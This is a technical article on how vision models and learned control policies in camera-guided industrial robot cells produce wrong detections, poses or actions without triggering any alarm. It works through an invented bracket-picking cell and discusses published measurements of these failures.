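# Silent model failures in industrial robots: how wrong detections escape alarms and how to map them

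## The robot cell and what counts as a silent failure

An industrial robot is a programmable arm that moves parts or tools in a factory. In the classic arrangement, an engineer teaches the arm a fixed path, and other equipment brings every part to exactly the same spot. With a camera, the position of the parts can vary. Software finds the part in an image, works out its position and orientation, and sends them to the robot, which moves to the part. Older vision software followed rules that an engineer wrote, but now the software is often a learned model, which is a program trained on example images.

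When a learned model makes a mistake, the equipment around it usually keeps working. The camera delivers its image, the network carries the data, and the robot goes where the model's output directs it, so no fault appears on any screen. The textbook chapter *Robust AI* contrasts this with ordinary software, which tends to fail with a crash or an error message. In a factory, a model's mistake can put the wrong part into an assembly, cause a gripper to bend a bracket or, far more seriously, keep a robot moving because the model missed a person.

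*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (International Federation of Robotics, 2026) reports that a record five million industrial robots were in operation in 2025, up 9% on the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 new robots that year. The federation names artificial intelligence and machine vision among the advances that are widening what robots can do, but it does not say what share of robots use a camera or a learned model. At most five million industrial robots could therefore have silent model failures, and the true number may be far lower.

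### The parts of the cell

Engineers call a robot and the equipment around it a cell. In a camera-guided cell, the lighting matters as much as the camera. Bare metal reflects lamps and windows, and a reflection can wipe out part of an image or leave holes in the data of a depth camera, which records each point's distance as well as its colour. *Pickalo* (Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2026) measured how poor depth data affects grasping, using shiny cylindrical parts and an inexpensive camera on the robot's wrist. With the camera's raw distance data, 88.5% of grasps succeeded over 30 minutes, compared with 96.3% when a separate model rebuilt the distance data first.

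The vision model takes the image and returns a list of objects, each with a class (what the object is), a confidence score (a number between 0 and 1, which need not equal the chance that the result is right) and a pose. The pose is the object's position and orientation, which the robot uses to plan its grasp. A full pose has six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. Some cells use two models, a detector that finds the objects and an estimator that computes their poses.

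A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is the industrial computer that sequences the machines in the cell. It starts the camera, releases the robot and closes the clamp. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a PLC in its glossary as a solid-state control system with user-programmable memory for functions such as input and output control, logic, timing and counting. The robot controller is a separate computer that turns a target pose into movements of the arm's motors. The gripper is at the end of the arm, and many electric grippers measure how far their fingers have closed.

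SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) is the software that collects signals from the controllers and shows operators states, trends and alarms. NIST's entry *SCADA* describes larger installations, such as pipelines and power grids, where the software gathers data and controls equipment over long distances. In factories, people commonly use the term for the same kind of software on a single site.

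### One pick in an example cell

An invented cell serves as the running example. A camera-guided robot takes left-hand and right-hand metal brackets, which are mirror images of each other, out of a bin and loads them into an assembly fixture. The fixture has a separate nest for each hand. One pick runs as follows:

1. The PLC sends the vision system a start signal.
2. The camera records the bin, with a distance for each point.
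3. The detector finds the brackets, labels each one left-hand or right-hand, and drops any result whose confidence score falls below a set threshold.
4. The pose estimator computes how each remaining bracket lies and scores how well the bracket's design model fits the measured surface.
5. The planner goes through a stored list of grasps, discards those in which the gripper would hit the bin or a neighbouring bracket, and selects the best of the rest.
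6. The vision system returns its result, and the PLC releases the robot.
7. The arm follows the planned path and the gripper closes. The width between its fingers shows whether they hold anything.
8. The robot places the bracket in the nest for its class, and the PLC starts the next cycle.

The PLC and vision system communicate in a way that the OPC Foundation's *Introduction to Machine Vision systems* describes as common in factories. The PLC sends the start signal, waits for an answer, and continues based on the answer. Steps 3 to 5 resemble a system that *Picking Bins Empty* (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, 2026) tested on three automotive parts.

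The image does not change after step 2, and in many cells nothing later in the pick corrects it. Tarsi and colleagues built a robot that ran each planned path open loop, meaning it did not adjust the path to new images along the way. During the movement, their software relied on the position and speed of the gripper's fingers to recognise a failed grasp.

The example cell makes 600 picks an hour for 16 hours a day, for a total of 9,600 picks. It acts on a wrong result in one of every 500 picks, which is about 19 times a day, or roughly once every 50 minutes of operation.

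The pace is realistic. Tarsi and colleagues reached between 578 and 616 picks an hour with three kinds of metal part, although their robot released the parts into a second bin, and placing them carefully in a fixture would probably take longer. The error rate is an assumption without similar support. Bin-picking trials usually count failed grasps, which made up between 1% and 4% of attempts in *Pickalo* and 2 of 231 in the conventional configuration that Töper and colleagues used as a baseline. A failed grasp doesn't reliably indicate a wrong result, because a part can slip after a correct detection and a gripper can firmly grip the wrong part. Some of the 19 wrong results will trip a sensor at once, so 19 is an upper limit on the silent failures of an average day in this cell.

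### Four kinds of misdetection

A misdetection is any wrong detection result. It can take four forms, and each has its own effect on the robot.

| Misdetection | What is wrong with the output | Example with brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | A bracket is present but absent from the list | Three brackets lie flat against the bin wall. The list comes back empty, and the PLC calls for a new bin. |
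| Phantom object | The list contains a bracket that is not there | A bright reflection on the bin floor comes back as a bracket, and the gripper closes on air. |
| Wrong class | The bracket is there, but the label is wrong | A right-hand bracket comes back as left-hand, and the robot puts it in the left-hand nest. |
| Wrong pose | The label is right, but the position or orientation is wrong | A bracket comes back turned by 180 degrees, and the robot loads it back to front. |

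Published systems show how some of these failures arise. Töper and colleagues list missed objects as the reason parts stay behind in a bin, and inaccurate poses as a direct cause of imprecise grasps. Tarsi and colleagues found that whenever neighbouring parts surrounded a buried one, the model mistook the neighbours' side faces for the target's and placed the target closer to the camera than the measured surface. They added a filter that rejects poses that contradict the distance data in this way.

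One wrong result can also contain several errors. A phantom bracket always has a class and a pose too, and a bracket with the wrong label often has the wrong pose because the estimator fits the mirror-image design model to it. To count failures, it is enough to record the first error in the chain.

### The definition and its borderline cases

A silent failure is a model output that is wrong for the task and that the cell acts on without any component reporting a fault or alarm during that cycle.

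The term is also used in other ways, which can cause confusion when comparing figures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) applies it to detectors that confidently return nothing although objects are present. This includes missed objects but not the wrong-hand bracket. In the older literature on fault-tolerant computers, a silent failure means that a component stops sending anything, which is nearly the opposite of a model that keeps sending plausible results.

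If the camera's cable comes loose, the vision system receives no image and reports a fault, and the cell stops. This is an ordinary equipment failure because the model produced no output and the alarm worked. A silent failure could occur if the camera interface kept delivering an old image. The model would then detect brackets that the robot had already removed, possibly without a fault signal from any device.

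A low-confidence result sent to an operator is not silent either, because the robot has not acted on it and a person knows it is doubtful. The same holds if software handles the result instead of an operator. Töper and colleagues tested a system that rejected any pose with too low a score and had a second model plan a grasp directly from the distance data instead.

That system also recognised and got past 22 deadlocks over 15 bins, using grasps that an experienced user had defined. In 18 of them, it had located parts but had no collision-free grasp. Three came from errors in the initial detection step and one from a low pose score. These figures suggest that perception seldom stopped the cell. They cannot show how often perception was wrong, because a confident wrong pose leads to a movement and would never be counted as a deadlock.

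Now suppose the model estimates a bracket's position with an error of 8 mm. The gripper comes down on the bracket's edge, the contact force exceeds the robot's limit, and the controller stops the arm with an alarm. The failure is not silent because the alarm occurs during the cycle. The cause may still go unnoticed, since the alarm text describes a collision or excessive force, and an operator who clears it and restarts the cell has no particular reason to suspect the model.

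The wrong-hand bracket meets all three conditions. The robot grips it firmly and places it in the wrong nest, and every signal is normal. An hour later, a worker at the assembly station finds that the holes do not line up. The failure still counts as silent because no signal revealed it during its cycle. The assembly station is its detection point, the first place in the process where the failure changes something that a person or device observes.

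Missing an object makes the model's output incomplete, but not always wrong for the task. If the model lists 39 of 40 brackets and the robot picks one of the 39, the output has served its purpose, and the model can detect the fortieth bracket in the next image. The same omission is a failure if the gripper strikes the unlisted bracket on its way down. Tarsi and colleagues saw collisions with undetected parts, and better distance data reduced them. It is also a failure if the unlisted brackets are the last ones and the bin leaves the cell with them still inside.

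### Silent to whom, and for how long

Whether a failure counts as silent depends on who or what observes it. Töper and colleagues judged each grasp automatically from the width of the closed gripper. In rare cases, one of their parts came up entangled with another, which the width reading could not reveal. People beside the robot put the entangled parts back by hand. The vision result may well have been correct, so these cases are not necessarily model failures. But the software could not detect a problem that anyone standing there could see, and an unattended cell would have only the software to detect it.

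A measure of success can also hide failures in this way. Tarsi and colleagues counted a grasp as successful if the part left the first bin safely and ended up in the second, "regardless of its final pose". This criterion is reasonable for moving parts between bins, but in the bracket cell it would count every back-to-front bracket as a success if the gripper held it firmly.

The time window matters just as much. One cycle is a useful window because the cell can still reject the part until the cycle ends. If the window were a whole shift, the wrong-hand bracket found after an hour would no longer count as a silent failure, and the same cell with the same model would have a lower count. A plant that states a rate of silent failures should therefore state which devices and people were observing, and over what period.

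Some cells also overlap their cycles to save time. Tarsi and colleagues' computer processed the next image while the arm was still carrying out the previous pick. Under the definition, a cycle is one pick, from its image to the placed part, and an alarm counts only for the pick that caused it.

Finding an error late makes it more expensive to fix. In the hour before the worker finds the wrong bracket, the cell makes another 600 picks. If the error was a one-off, only one assembly needs rework. If a lamp has dimmed and the model now regularly confuses left-hand and right-hand brackets, any bracket picked since then could be wrong, and someone has to inspect at least 600 of them.

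### A correct result for a badly specified task

Sometimes the robot does the wrong thing even though the model's result is correct. For example, someone may have selected left-hand brackets in the PLC when the production order calls for right-hand ones. The model finds a left-hand bracket and returns the correct class and pose, the robot loads it, and the assembly is wrong. No alarm sounds in this case either, and to the worker at the next station it looks exactly like a misdetection. The robot may also load a cracked bracket. The model's task is only to identify whether a bracket is left-hand or right-hand and how it lies, so it has no output for cracks.

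Comparing the model's output with the part itself, under the task as written, distinguishes these cases. If the output was "left-hand" and the bracket is left-hand, the model did what the task required and the specification is at fault. The remedy is to correct the order or add an inspection for cracks, since more training images will not help. If the output doesn't match the part, the result is a misdetection, even when a person caused it, such as a technician who swapped the two labels in the training data.

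A failure caused by a camera knocked out of position is harder to classify. The model may locate the bracket correctly in the image, while the conversion from image to robot coordinates still assumes the camera's old position. It makes sense to record this as a wrong pose caused by calibration, because the robot acts on the converted pose and its gripper arrives in the wrong place whether the error comes from the model or the conversion.

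## How a vision model returns a wrong result without an error

A vision model runs a fixed calculation that multiplies and adds pixel values through many layers. It produces numbers that other software turns into a list of objects. The vision system reports a fault if the calculation cannot run, but a wrong list still arrives in the usual time and format.

### From the image to the output list

Suppose one bracket in the example cell lies in the shadow of the bin wall and is darker than the rest. The camera records the bin in an image of 1,440 by 1,080 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 255. The model accepts any image of this size, even a blurred or completely black one, unless an engineer has added a separate check. *BioDet* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detection system for industrial parts that includes such a check. The software averages the pixel values and brightens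 the image if the average is below 50.

The network's first layers turn the pixels into features, numbers that represent patterns such as edges, corners and textures, which the network learned from its training images. Factory cameras often record in greyscale, whereas the large general-purpose networks that Hu and colleagues used had learned mainly from colour photographs. Such a difference between a model's training images and the images it now receives is called distribution shift. The network computes features whether or not the images have shifted. The shaded bracket's features are weak because its edges hardly stand out from the bin.

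The model uses the features to propose regions that might contain a part. It can propose thousands per image, and many cover only background. Hu and colleagues reduced the number of regions by using another model to locate the container and cropping the image to it. They measured the effect in average precision (AP), a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a model finds more of the parts, returns fewer false detections and outlines parts more accurately. On the Industrial Plenoptic Dataset (IPD), which has harsh lighting and cluttered backgrounds, cropping and brightening together raised AP from 30.0 to 47.3. With a faster segmentation network, brightening alone added 0.2 points and cropping alone added 12.3. Much of the error had therefore come from background regions that the system matched to parts. The networks had not trained on these parts and worked from design models of them, which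 is harder than the task in the bracket cell.

Each candidate then receives a score for every class. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe the closed-world assumption behind most networks that every input belongs to a known category. Hu and colleagues' system compares each candidate with rendered views of the design models and assigns the label of the best match, even if all the matches are poor.

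Next, the software drops every candidate whose confidence score is below a threshold. The shaded bracket scores 0.46 and the threshold is 0.50, so the software removes it from the list. If it was the last bracket in the bin, the list is now empty. An empty list is a valid result, since every bin is eventually emptied, so the PLC calls for a new bin with the bracket still inside the old one. A threshold of 0.40 would have kept the bracket but also let through a reflection that scored 0.43, so engineers who adjust the threshold have to trade missed objects against false detections.

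Several of the remaining candidates usually cover the same bracket, so most detectors remove duplicates. The common method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose two brackets, each 100 by 60 pixels, lie almost on top of each other, offset by 20 pixels along the long side. Their boxes share 4,800 pixels and together cover 7,200, so the overlap is 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the software deletes the box around one of the real brackets as a duplicate. Many systems compare only boxes with the same label, so a single bracket can stay on the list twice, once as left-hand and once as right-hand.

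Unless someone has set up a log of discarded candidates, only the output list remains, with no trace of the bracket at 0.46 or the deleted duplicate.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) took first and third place in a 2025 bin-picking competition. In *Lessons and Winning Solutions in Industrial Object Detection and Pose Estimation*, they found that a standard detector applied directly to images of industrial parts confused similar parts, missed small ones and detected parts that were not there. They then trained a separate model for each kind of part, ran detection on four overlapping sections of the image as well as on the whole, and added filters for implausible results. The complete system reached an average precision (AP) of 80.9 on IPD. AP was 61.4 with one shared model for all parts and 67.0 without the image sections.

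The version with the shared model was the worse detector, but it returned more boxes than the complete system (22,067 versus 19,191), so the number of boxes did not reveal the problem. The filters can also cause errors. One of them deletes boxes near the image border because the parts in that competition always lay near the centre. In a factory where someone has moved the camera, the same filter would delete correct detections.

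### What a confidence score means

A network first gives each class a raw score, which can be any number. Many models convert raw scores into confidence scores with the softmax function. For class i out of K classes, with raw scores s(1) to s(K), it is:

confidence(i) = exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))]

Suppose the bracket model computes a raw score of 4.0 for "left" and 1.2 for "right". The exponentials of these scores are 54.6 and 3.3, and 54.6 divided by their sum, 57.9, is 0.94. The model therefore returns "left" with 94% confidence.

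If a third part from another order has fallen into the bin and its shape happens to produce the same raw scores, the result is again 94%. The two confidence scores must add up to 1, which leaves no share for "something else". They also depend only on the difference between the raw scores, so raw scores of −3.0 and −5.8 give 94% too, even though scores that low could mean that the object hardly resembles either bracket.

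Other detectors score each class separately with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s is the raw score. A raw score of −3.0 then gives a confidence of about 5%, which is below the threshold, so the detector discards the object. This helps only if the unfamiliar part produces low raw scores. Training on left-hand and right-hand brackets does not ensure that, and a part with a similar outline and holes may well score high.

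A model is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often its results are right. About 94% of results with a score near 0.94 should then be right. Even if every pick in the example cell had a calibrated score of 0.94, the robot would act on about 36 wrong results an hour.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, engineers sort test results into groups with similar confidence and take the gap between mean confidence and actual accuracy in each group. They then average the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of all results:

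expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (results in group / all results) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

In an invented example, the bracket cell produces 1,000 test results. In one group of 800, the mean confidence is 0.96 and 97% are right, a gap of 0.01. In the other 200, the mean confidence is 0.70 and 60% are right, a gap of 0.10. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028, which looks good. If someone then moves the lamp, and accuracy falls to 80% and 40% while the confidence scores stay the same, the calibration error rises to 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.188.

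If the error rate rises while the confidence scores stay the same, nobody in the plant would notice the rise from the scores. To compute accuracy, someone has to compare the results with the actual parts, and plants normally do that with test images before the system goes into operation. The calibration measured then is valid for similar images. Rahman and colleagues report that deep networks often give wrong results with high confidence on data that differ from their training and test sets. A high score is therefore weakest as evidence on unfamiliar data, where a plant would most want to rely on it. For this reason, separate monitoring methods try to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

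The measure is also limited for detectors because it covers only the objects on the output list. The shaded bracket is not on that list because its score fell below the threshold, so a detector can be well calibrated and still miss many parts.

### Errors in the pose

A vision model can label a bracket correctly and still get its pose wrong. If the estimated angle is off by 2 degrees and the robot grips the bracket at one end, a hole 150 mm from the grip is displaced by 150 × sin(2°), or about 5 mm. The gripper closes properly and the finger width is normal, but the hole misses its pin in the fixture. The angle would have to be accurate to within about 0.4 degrees to keep the hole within 1 mm of its correct position.

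Nearly symmetric parts cause much larger angle errors. If a bracket looks the same after a half turn except for one small hole, the model can only use that hole to distinguish the two opposite poses. In an image 1,440 pixels wide that covers 720 mm, a 6 mm hole is 12 pixels across. If the detector first shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels, the hole is only about 5 pixels across, and some glare can hide it. The design model fits the measured surface almost equally well in both poses, so the fit score doesn't reveal the error either.

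Metal surfaces add errors to depth data. In *XYZ-IBD*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded 15 metal parts, most of them symmetric, in 75 bin scenes with an average of 22 parts per image. To obtain reliable reference distances, they coated the parts with an anti-reflection spray and recorded every scene from 50 viewpoints. They waited 15 minutes for the spray to evaporate, then repeated the recording with the bare metal, which is what a production cell has to work with. More images do not automatically solve the problem. When Tarsi and colleagues combined several depth images of the same scene, the method corrected for reflections but did not improve the general quality of the depth data, and the extra robot movements took time.

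Missing depth data can produce a pose that looks complete. One method tested by Huang, Li and colleagues uses the median distance inside a part's outline as the part's distance from the camera. If glare has removed most of the points on a bracket and the outline includes the edge of a neighbour lying 20 mm higher, more than half of the remaining points may belong to the neighbour. The method then returns the neighbour's height, and the gripper closes 20 mm too high. On IPD, Hu and colleagues found that inaccurate depth data caused their cropping step to treat regions with parts as background. Average precision was 42.6 when this step used depth images and 47.3 when it used colour images.

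Detection errors also carry over into the pose. When Hu and colleagues fed their improved detections into an unchanged pose estimator, its average recall on IPD, a score for how many poses are close enough to the truth, rose from 40.9 to 61.9. They also observed that a rough outline often led to a reliable pose as long as the part was identified correctly. For the bracket cell, this suggests that a wrong label does more damage than an inexact box.

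If a camera moves after calibration, every pose shifts. Huang, Liang and colleagues placed their cameras 600 to 1,000 mm from the parts. At that distance, a half-degree turn of the mount displaces each position by 5 to 9 mm. The image looks normal and the confidence scores do not fall.

The size of pose errors with unfamiliar parts depends strongly on the number of views. *OV-PEAR* (2026) tested objects that were new to the system on a workbench, and reports an average error in the position of an object's centre of 2.88 cm from one view and 1.28 cm from four. Either error would be too large for the bracket fixture. These figures apply when the system has to build its own model of the object first, so a plant that has the design model of every part can expect better results.

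### Sudden, gradual and intermittent causes

The physical causes of a misdetection differ in how fast they act, and this affects how a plant can recognise them later.

| Speed | Cause | What changes | Likely effect in the bracket cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new part in the bin | The shape is absent from the training images | The model labels it left-hand or right-hand |
| Sudden | A moved lamp | Shadows and reflections fall on other surfaces | Brackets along one wall drop below the threshold |
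| Gradual | A dirty lens | The image loses contrast and sharpness | The model confuses the two hands more often |
| Gradual | An ageing lamp | The image becomes darker | The darkest brackets disappear first |
| Gradual | Wear of the press tool that makes the brackets | Edges become rounder and dimensions drift | The design model fits less well, and poses become less exact |
| Intermittent | Sunlight through a window | A bright strip crosses the bin at certain hours | The model misses brackets inside the strip |
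| Intermittent | Glare from a tilted part | A bright spot hides an edge or leaves a hole in the depth data | One image yields a phantom object or a wrong pose |

Vision models can be much less accurate on parts they weren't trained on. Liang and Osorio Rivera (2026), in *Reproducing INP-Former*, took an inspection model trained on one collection of industrial parts and applied it, unchanged, to two others. They measured AUROC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen image of a defective part higher than a randomly chosen image of a good one. Guessing gives 50%. The unchanged model reached 69.2% on one collection and 51.5% on the other, while the same type of model reached 99.7% and 98.9% after full training on each collection. For part detection, *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* reports that the best method for parts outside its training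 data was 53% less accurate than the best method for parts it had trained on.

A detection threshold can turn a gradual change into a sudden failure. Suppose the threshold is 0.50, and a bracket near the bin wall scores 0.60 under a new lamp and loses 0.01 a month as the lamp fades. For ten months the robot picks brackets there without trouble. In the eleventh month the score falls to 0.49, and the model starts to miss them. A technician looking for something that changed that week will find nothing, because the lamp has been fading since it was installed.

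A daily average can obscure an intermittent cause of errors. The example cell acts on about 19 wrong results a day. If sunlight causes 12 of them within one half-hour, the error rate is 12 in 300 picks, or 4%, in that half-hour and 7 in 9,300, or less than 0.1%, in the rest of the day. The daily rate of one in 500 describes neither period well, and a test run on a cloudy morning would miss the problem.

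The remedy for a failure depends on where it enters the system, not on how fast its cause develops. In *From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness*, Zhou, Ang and colleagues (2026) sort failures in industrial inspection by where they enter. The training data can be too few or too uniform, the training procedure can optimise for the wrong goal, or the image can lose information before it reaches the network. In their tests on images of turbine blades, adding varied training images to fill a gap in a dataset's coverage raised detection accuracy from 0.290 to 0.599. In another test, a better-chosen training goal raised it from 0.588 to 0.710 with a model of the same size. A dirty lens causes a loss of image information. Retraining on blurred images may help somewhat, but cleaning the lens restores detail that training cannot recover.

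### Faults in memory and processors

The computer that runs the model can also introduce errors. A network stores millions of numbers, called weights. Radiation, a voltage disturbance or a defective memory cell can flip one bit of a weight from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. This doesn't affect the program code, so the software keeps running.

The size of the change depends on which bit flips. The common 32-bit format stores a weight as a sign, an exponent and the digits of the number. If the weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit of the digits changes it by about 0.00000006, which has no practical effect. Flipping the lowest bit of the exponent doubles the weight to 1.0, and flipping the highest turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Many industrial systems store weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save time, which limits the change from a single flip to 128 steps. For example, a flip in the top bit turns a stored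 value of 20 into −108.

An extremely large weight can push later results beyond the range of the number format. The computer then continues with special values for "infinity" and "not a number". Under the standard rules of computer arithmetic, any greater-than or less-than comparison with "not a number" is false. If every score is "not a number", a filter that keeps boxes scoring above 0.50 returns an empty list, while a filter that drops boxes scoring below 0.50 passes them all to the next step. The software may not crash in either case.

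Smaller changes are harder to notice. If a weight doubles, the model may slightly favour "left" over "right", which changes the label only for brackets whose raw scores were already close. A processor error during one calculation affects one image, whereas a changed weight affects every image until the software reloads the weights. A restart therefore removes both the error and the evidence of it. Error-correcting memory repairs single flipped bits, but not mistakes in the processor's arithmetic.

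The arithmetic shows how large an error can be, but not how often one changes a detection. That rate depends on the hardware, the number format and the position of the faulty weight in the network. A plant shouldn't assume that such faults cause either none or a large share of its 19 wrong results a day.

### Measurements on industrial images under changed conditions

The clearest evidence on lighting comes from anomaly detection, in which a model learns from images of good parts and then marks whatever deviates from them. Such a model inspects parts rather than guiding a gripper, but it builds on the same kind of image features. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced more than 8,000 images of eight kinds of object, including sheet metal and glass vials, because models had nearly reached the maximum score on older datasets. According to MVTec, the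 software company that publishes the dataset, one hidden set of test images uses regular lighting and another shows the same scenes under varied lighting, so a difference between a model's scores on the two sets can be attributed to the lighting.

*SuperAD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists pixel-level F1 scores for eight methods on both sets. The score is high only if a model marks most of the defective pixels and few good ones. Six of the eight methods appear here.

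| Method | F1, regular lighting (%) | F1, varied lighting (%) | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFlow | 21.8 | 9.0 | 59% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7 | 8.7 | 51% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4 | 8.0 | 48% |
| Reverse distillation (RD) | 18.1 | 16.7 | 8% |
| PatchCore | 3.7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| SuperAD | 47.8 | 43.2 | 10% |

A high score under regular lighting did not guarantee that a method would work well when the lighting changed. MSFlow scored highest of the older methods under regular lighting, but its score fell the most under changed lighting. SuperAD's score fell only a little, but Zhang and colleagues had set its threshold using the public test images, which include every lighting condition. A plant could set a threshold this way only if it already had labelled images taken under the changed lighting. SuperAD still marked bright reflections as defects and missed blurred objects.

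Lighting is a secondary reason for these low scores. In the study by Liang and Osorio Rivera, a newer model's AUROC fell from 99.7% on an older collection to 63.4% on MVTec AD 2, even after retraining on the new images. It reached only 68.2% under regular lighting alone, so most of the fall came from the harder objects and smaller defects. Underexposure lowered AUROC by another 4 points, while overexposure barely changed it. One of the other lighting changes lowered AUROC by less than 2 points but reduced the score for locating the defect from 32.8 to 23.5. These differences come from a single training run and 4 to 12 good images per object and lighting condition, so the individual figures are uncertain.

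Other changes can affect results as much as lighting does. *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026) replaced only the backgrounds in an older image collection and left the parts unchanged. The scores of common methods fell by 1.7 to 16 points, and in some cases their ranking changed. When both the items and their positions vary, detection may be little better than chance. On *Kaputt* (2025), a large collection of images for defect detection, no anomaly detection method or general vision-language model exceeded an AUROC of 56.96%, where 50% is chance.

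For robots that pick parts, the IPD images come closest to a lighting test. They show 20 industrial parts under three kinds of lighting, each with four exposure settings. Huang, Li and colleagues trained their detector with and without artificial changes in lighting. Average precision (AP) was 80.9 with the changes and 76.8 without them, a smaller difference than the one from using separate models for each part. This comparison measures the benefit of training for varied light, but not how much a detector's performance drops when the light in its own cell changes after installation.

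IPD is also one of the industrial datasets in BOP, a series of public benchmarks for pose estimation. In BOP's ranking for parts that the models had trained on, the best method reaches an AP of 84.1, but it combines several views and needs 375 seconds per image. The best single-view method reaches 70.2 in 0.9 seconds. The example cell has 6 seconds per pick, so only the weaker of the two would be fast enough. An AP of 70.2 does not mean that 30% of picks would fail, because AP counts every part in the image and includes very strict accuracy limits, whereas a robot needs only one good part per cycle and can choose the one with the best score.

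Nearly all of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately changed the lamps, exposures or backgrounds and recorded the results within a short period. The lighting experiments support the claim that a change in light can lower accuracy without stopping the model. They do not give a rate for lens dirt, lamp ageing or tool wear over months of production, so the speeds for these causes in the table above are based on optics and geometry.

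Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to how well a system works on a real robot, as a test at the 2025 competition showed. Huang, Li and colleagues entered two systems, which scored 0.54 and 0.31 on new parts, using a measure with limits between 2 and 20 mm. In the robot test with the same parts, the system that had scored 0.31 came first and the other came third. The team attributes this to two factors: grasping required less accuracy, and the winner found more of the parts. The organisers published only the ranking, so the number of failed grasps is unknown.

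## Learned control models that carry out the wrong action without a fault

A detector only returns where the parts are, and other software works out how the robot should move. A learned control model, which researchers call a policy, takes camera images and the robot's current position and directly returns the next movements of the arm and gripper.

### No detection result to inspect

Most policies learn from recordings of people steering a robot through a task. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a large model already trained on images and text from the internet, and it also takes a written instruction. In the bracket cell, the instruction could be "put a left-hand bracket in the left-hand nest", and a single VLA would replace the detector, the pose estimator and the planner.

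According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), many current policies plan a short sequence of movements, have the robot carry out the first few, and then plan again from a new image. If each plan has 16 movements and the robot carries out eight, the next plan covers the other eight again. The robot can therefore react when a bracket slides during the approach, which is impossible in a cell that takes one image per pick.

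A VLA's errors are harder to trace than a detector's. If a detector mistook a right-hand bracket for a left-hand one, an engineer can find the label "left" and its confidence score in the log. A VLA's log contains images and movements, but does not record which bracket the model treated as left-hand, or whether it distinguished the two types at all. A VLA also has no detection threshold to adjust.

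Some VLA models, such as OpenVLA, generate each movement as a series of symbols and compute a probability for each symbol. These probabilities could serve as a confidence score. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four such scores on ten simulated tasks with objects such as mugs and books. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. Guessing gives 50%, and the four scores reached between 49% and 53%, so OpenVLA's own probabilities hardly distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

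### Why a wrong action looks normal to the robot controller

The robot controller compares joint positions, speeds and motor torques with set limits. If a VLA puts a right-hand bracket in the left-hand nest, all these values stay within their limits, because the bracket weighs the same as its mirror image and the arm follows the same path as in a correct cycle.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Robot-WATCHDOG*, name three errors: gripping the wrong object, doing steps out of order and putting an object in the wrong place. The motion often looks normal during these errors, and the camera image may change very little.

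Ordering errors are especially hard to find in the motion data. *TIMID* (Gallego, Salanova et al., 2026) separates execution mistakes, such as a failed grasp, from procedural mistakes, in which each action may be correct but comes at the wrong time. It expresses the required order as a logical rule. In one of its tasks, no robot may visit a toy lion until a robot has visited a green ball. If the assembly in the bracket cell needed a washer underneath, a similar rule could be "no bracket until washer". A VLA that loaded the bracket first and then laid the washer on top would break this rule, even though both movements were normal.

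Sometimes the motion reveals the error. Rolland and colleagues tested three methods that compare each object's path separately with recorded demonstrations. They used a score that rises when alarms coincide with real failures. One method scored 0.71 on sorting vegetables, where chance is 0.32, but all three scored below chance on sorting waste from a moving conveyor. A plant can't assume that such a method will work on its own task just because it worked on another.

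### Or's definition of a silent physical-action failure

Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, proposes a definition for systems in which a separate check authorises or blocks each action before the robot carries it out. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is:

F = 1[decision = authorise] × 1[M = 0 or V = 0]

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. M is 1 if the action would be permissible in the true state of the world. V is 1 if the evidence available at that moment was good enough to act on. F is 1 when a silent physical-action failure occurs, meaning the system let an action through although it was wrong for the real situation or the evidence was too weak.

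| Situation in the bracket cell | Decision | M | V | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A left-hand bracket goes into the left-hand nest, and the image is current | Authorise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A right-hand bracket goes into the left-hand nest, and the image is current | Authorise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The image is old, but the bracket still lies where the image shows it | Authorise | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot is about to load a right-hand bracket into the left-hand nest, and the check stops it | Block | 0 | 1 | 0 |

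Under the definition used for the example cell so far, a successful pick from the old image is not a failure, because no output was wrong for the task. Or's definition counts it as a failure because the robot acted on poor evidence. Or's formula also ignores alarms that come later in the cycle, so F is still 1 if the gripper hits a bracket's edge and triggers an alarm. A plant that used Or's formula could therefore count more failures from the same cell.

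Or illustrates the definition with a warehouse robot travelling at 1.2 m/s. It needs 0.95 m to stop: 0.30 m while the system reacts, 0.45 m to brake and 0.20 m as a margin. A pallet blocks part of the view, so only 0.80 m is reliably clear, but an outdated map shows a free aisle. The motor controller may accept the command because it treats the map as valid. The system lacks a check that the map is recent enough to act on.

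The formula is hard to use during operation. Finding M requires knowing the true state of the world, so in the bracket cell someone has to examine the part afterwards. M also depends on the rules people have entered for the check. If nobody has entered the rule that each hand belongs in its own nest, the formula gives 0 for the wrong-hand bracket. In a cell without an authorisation step, every action goes through, so the first bracketed term in the formula is always 1.

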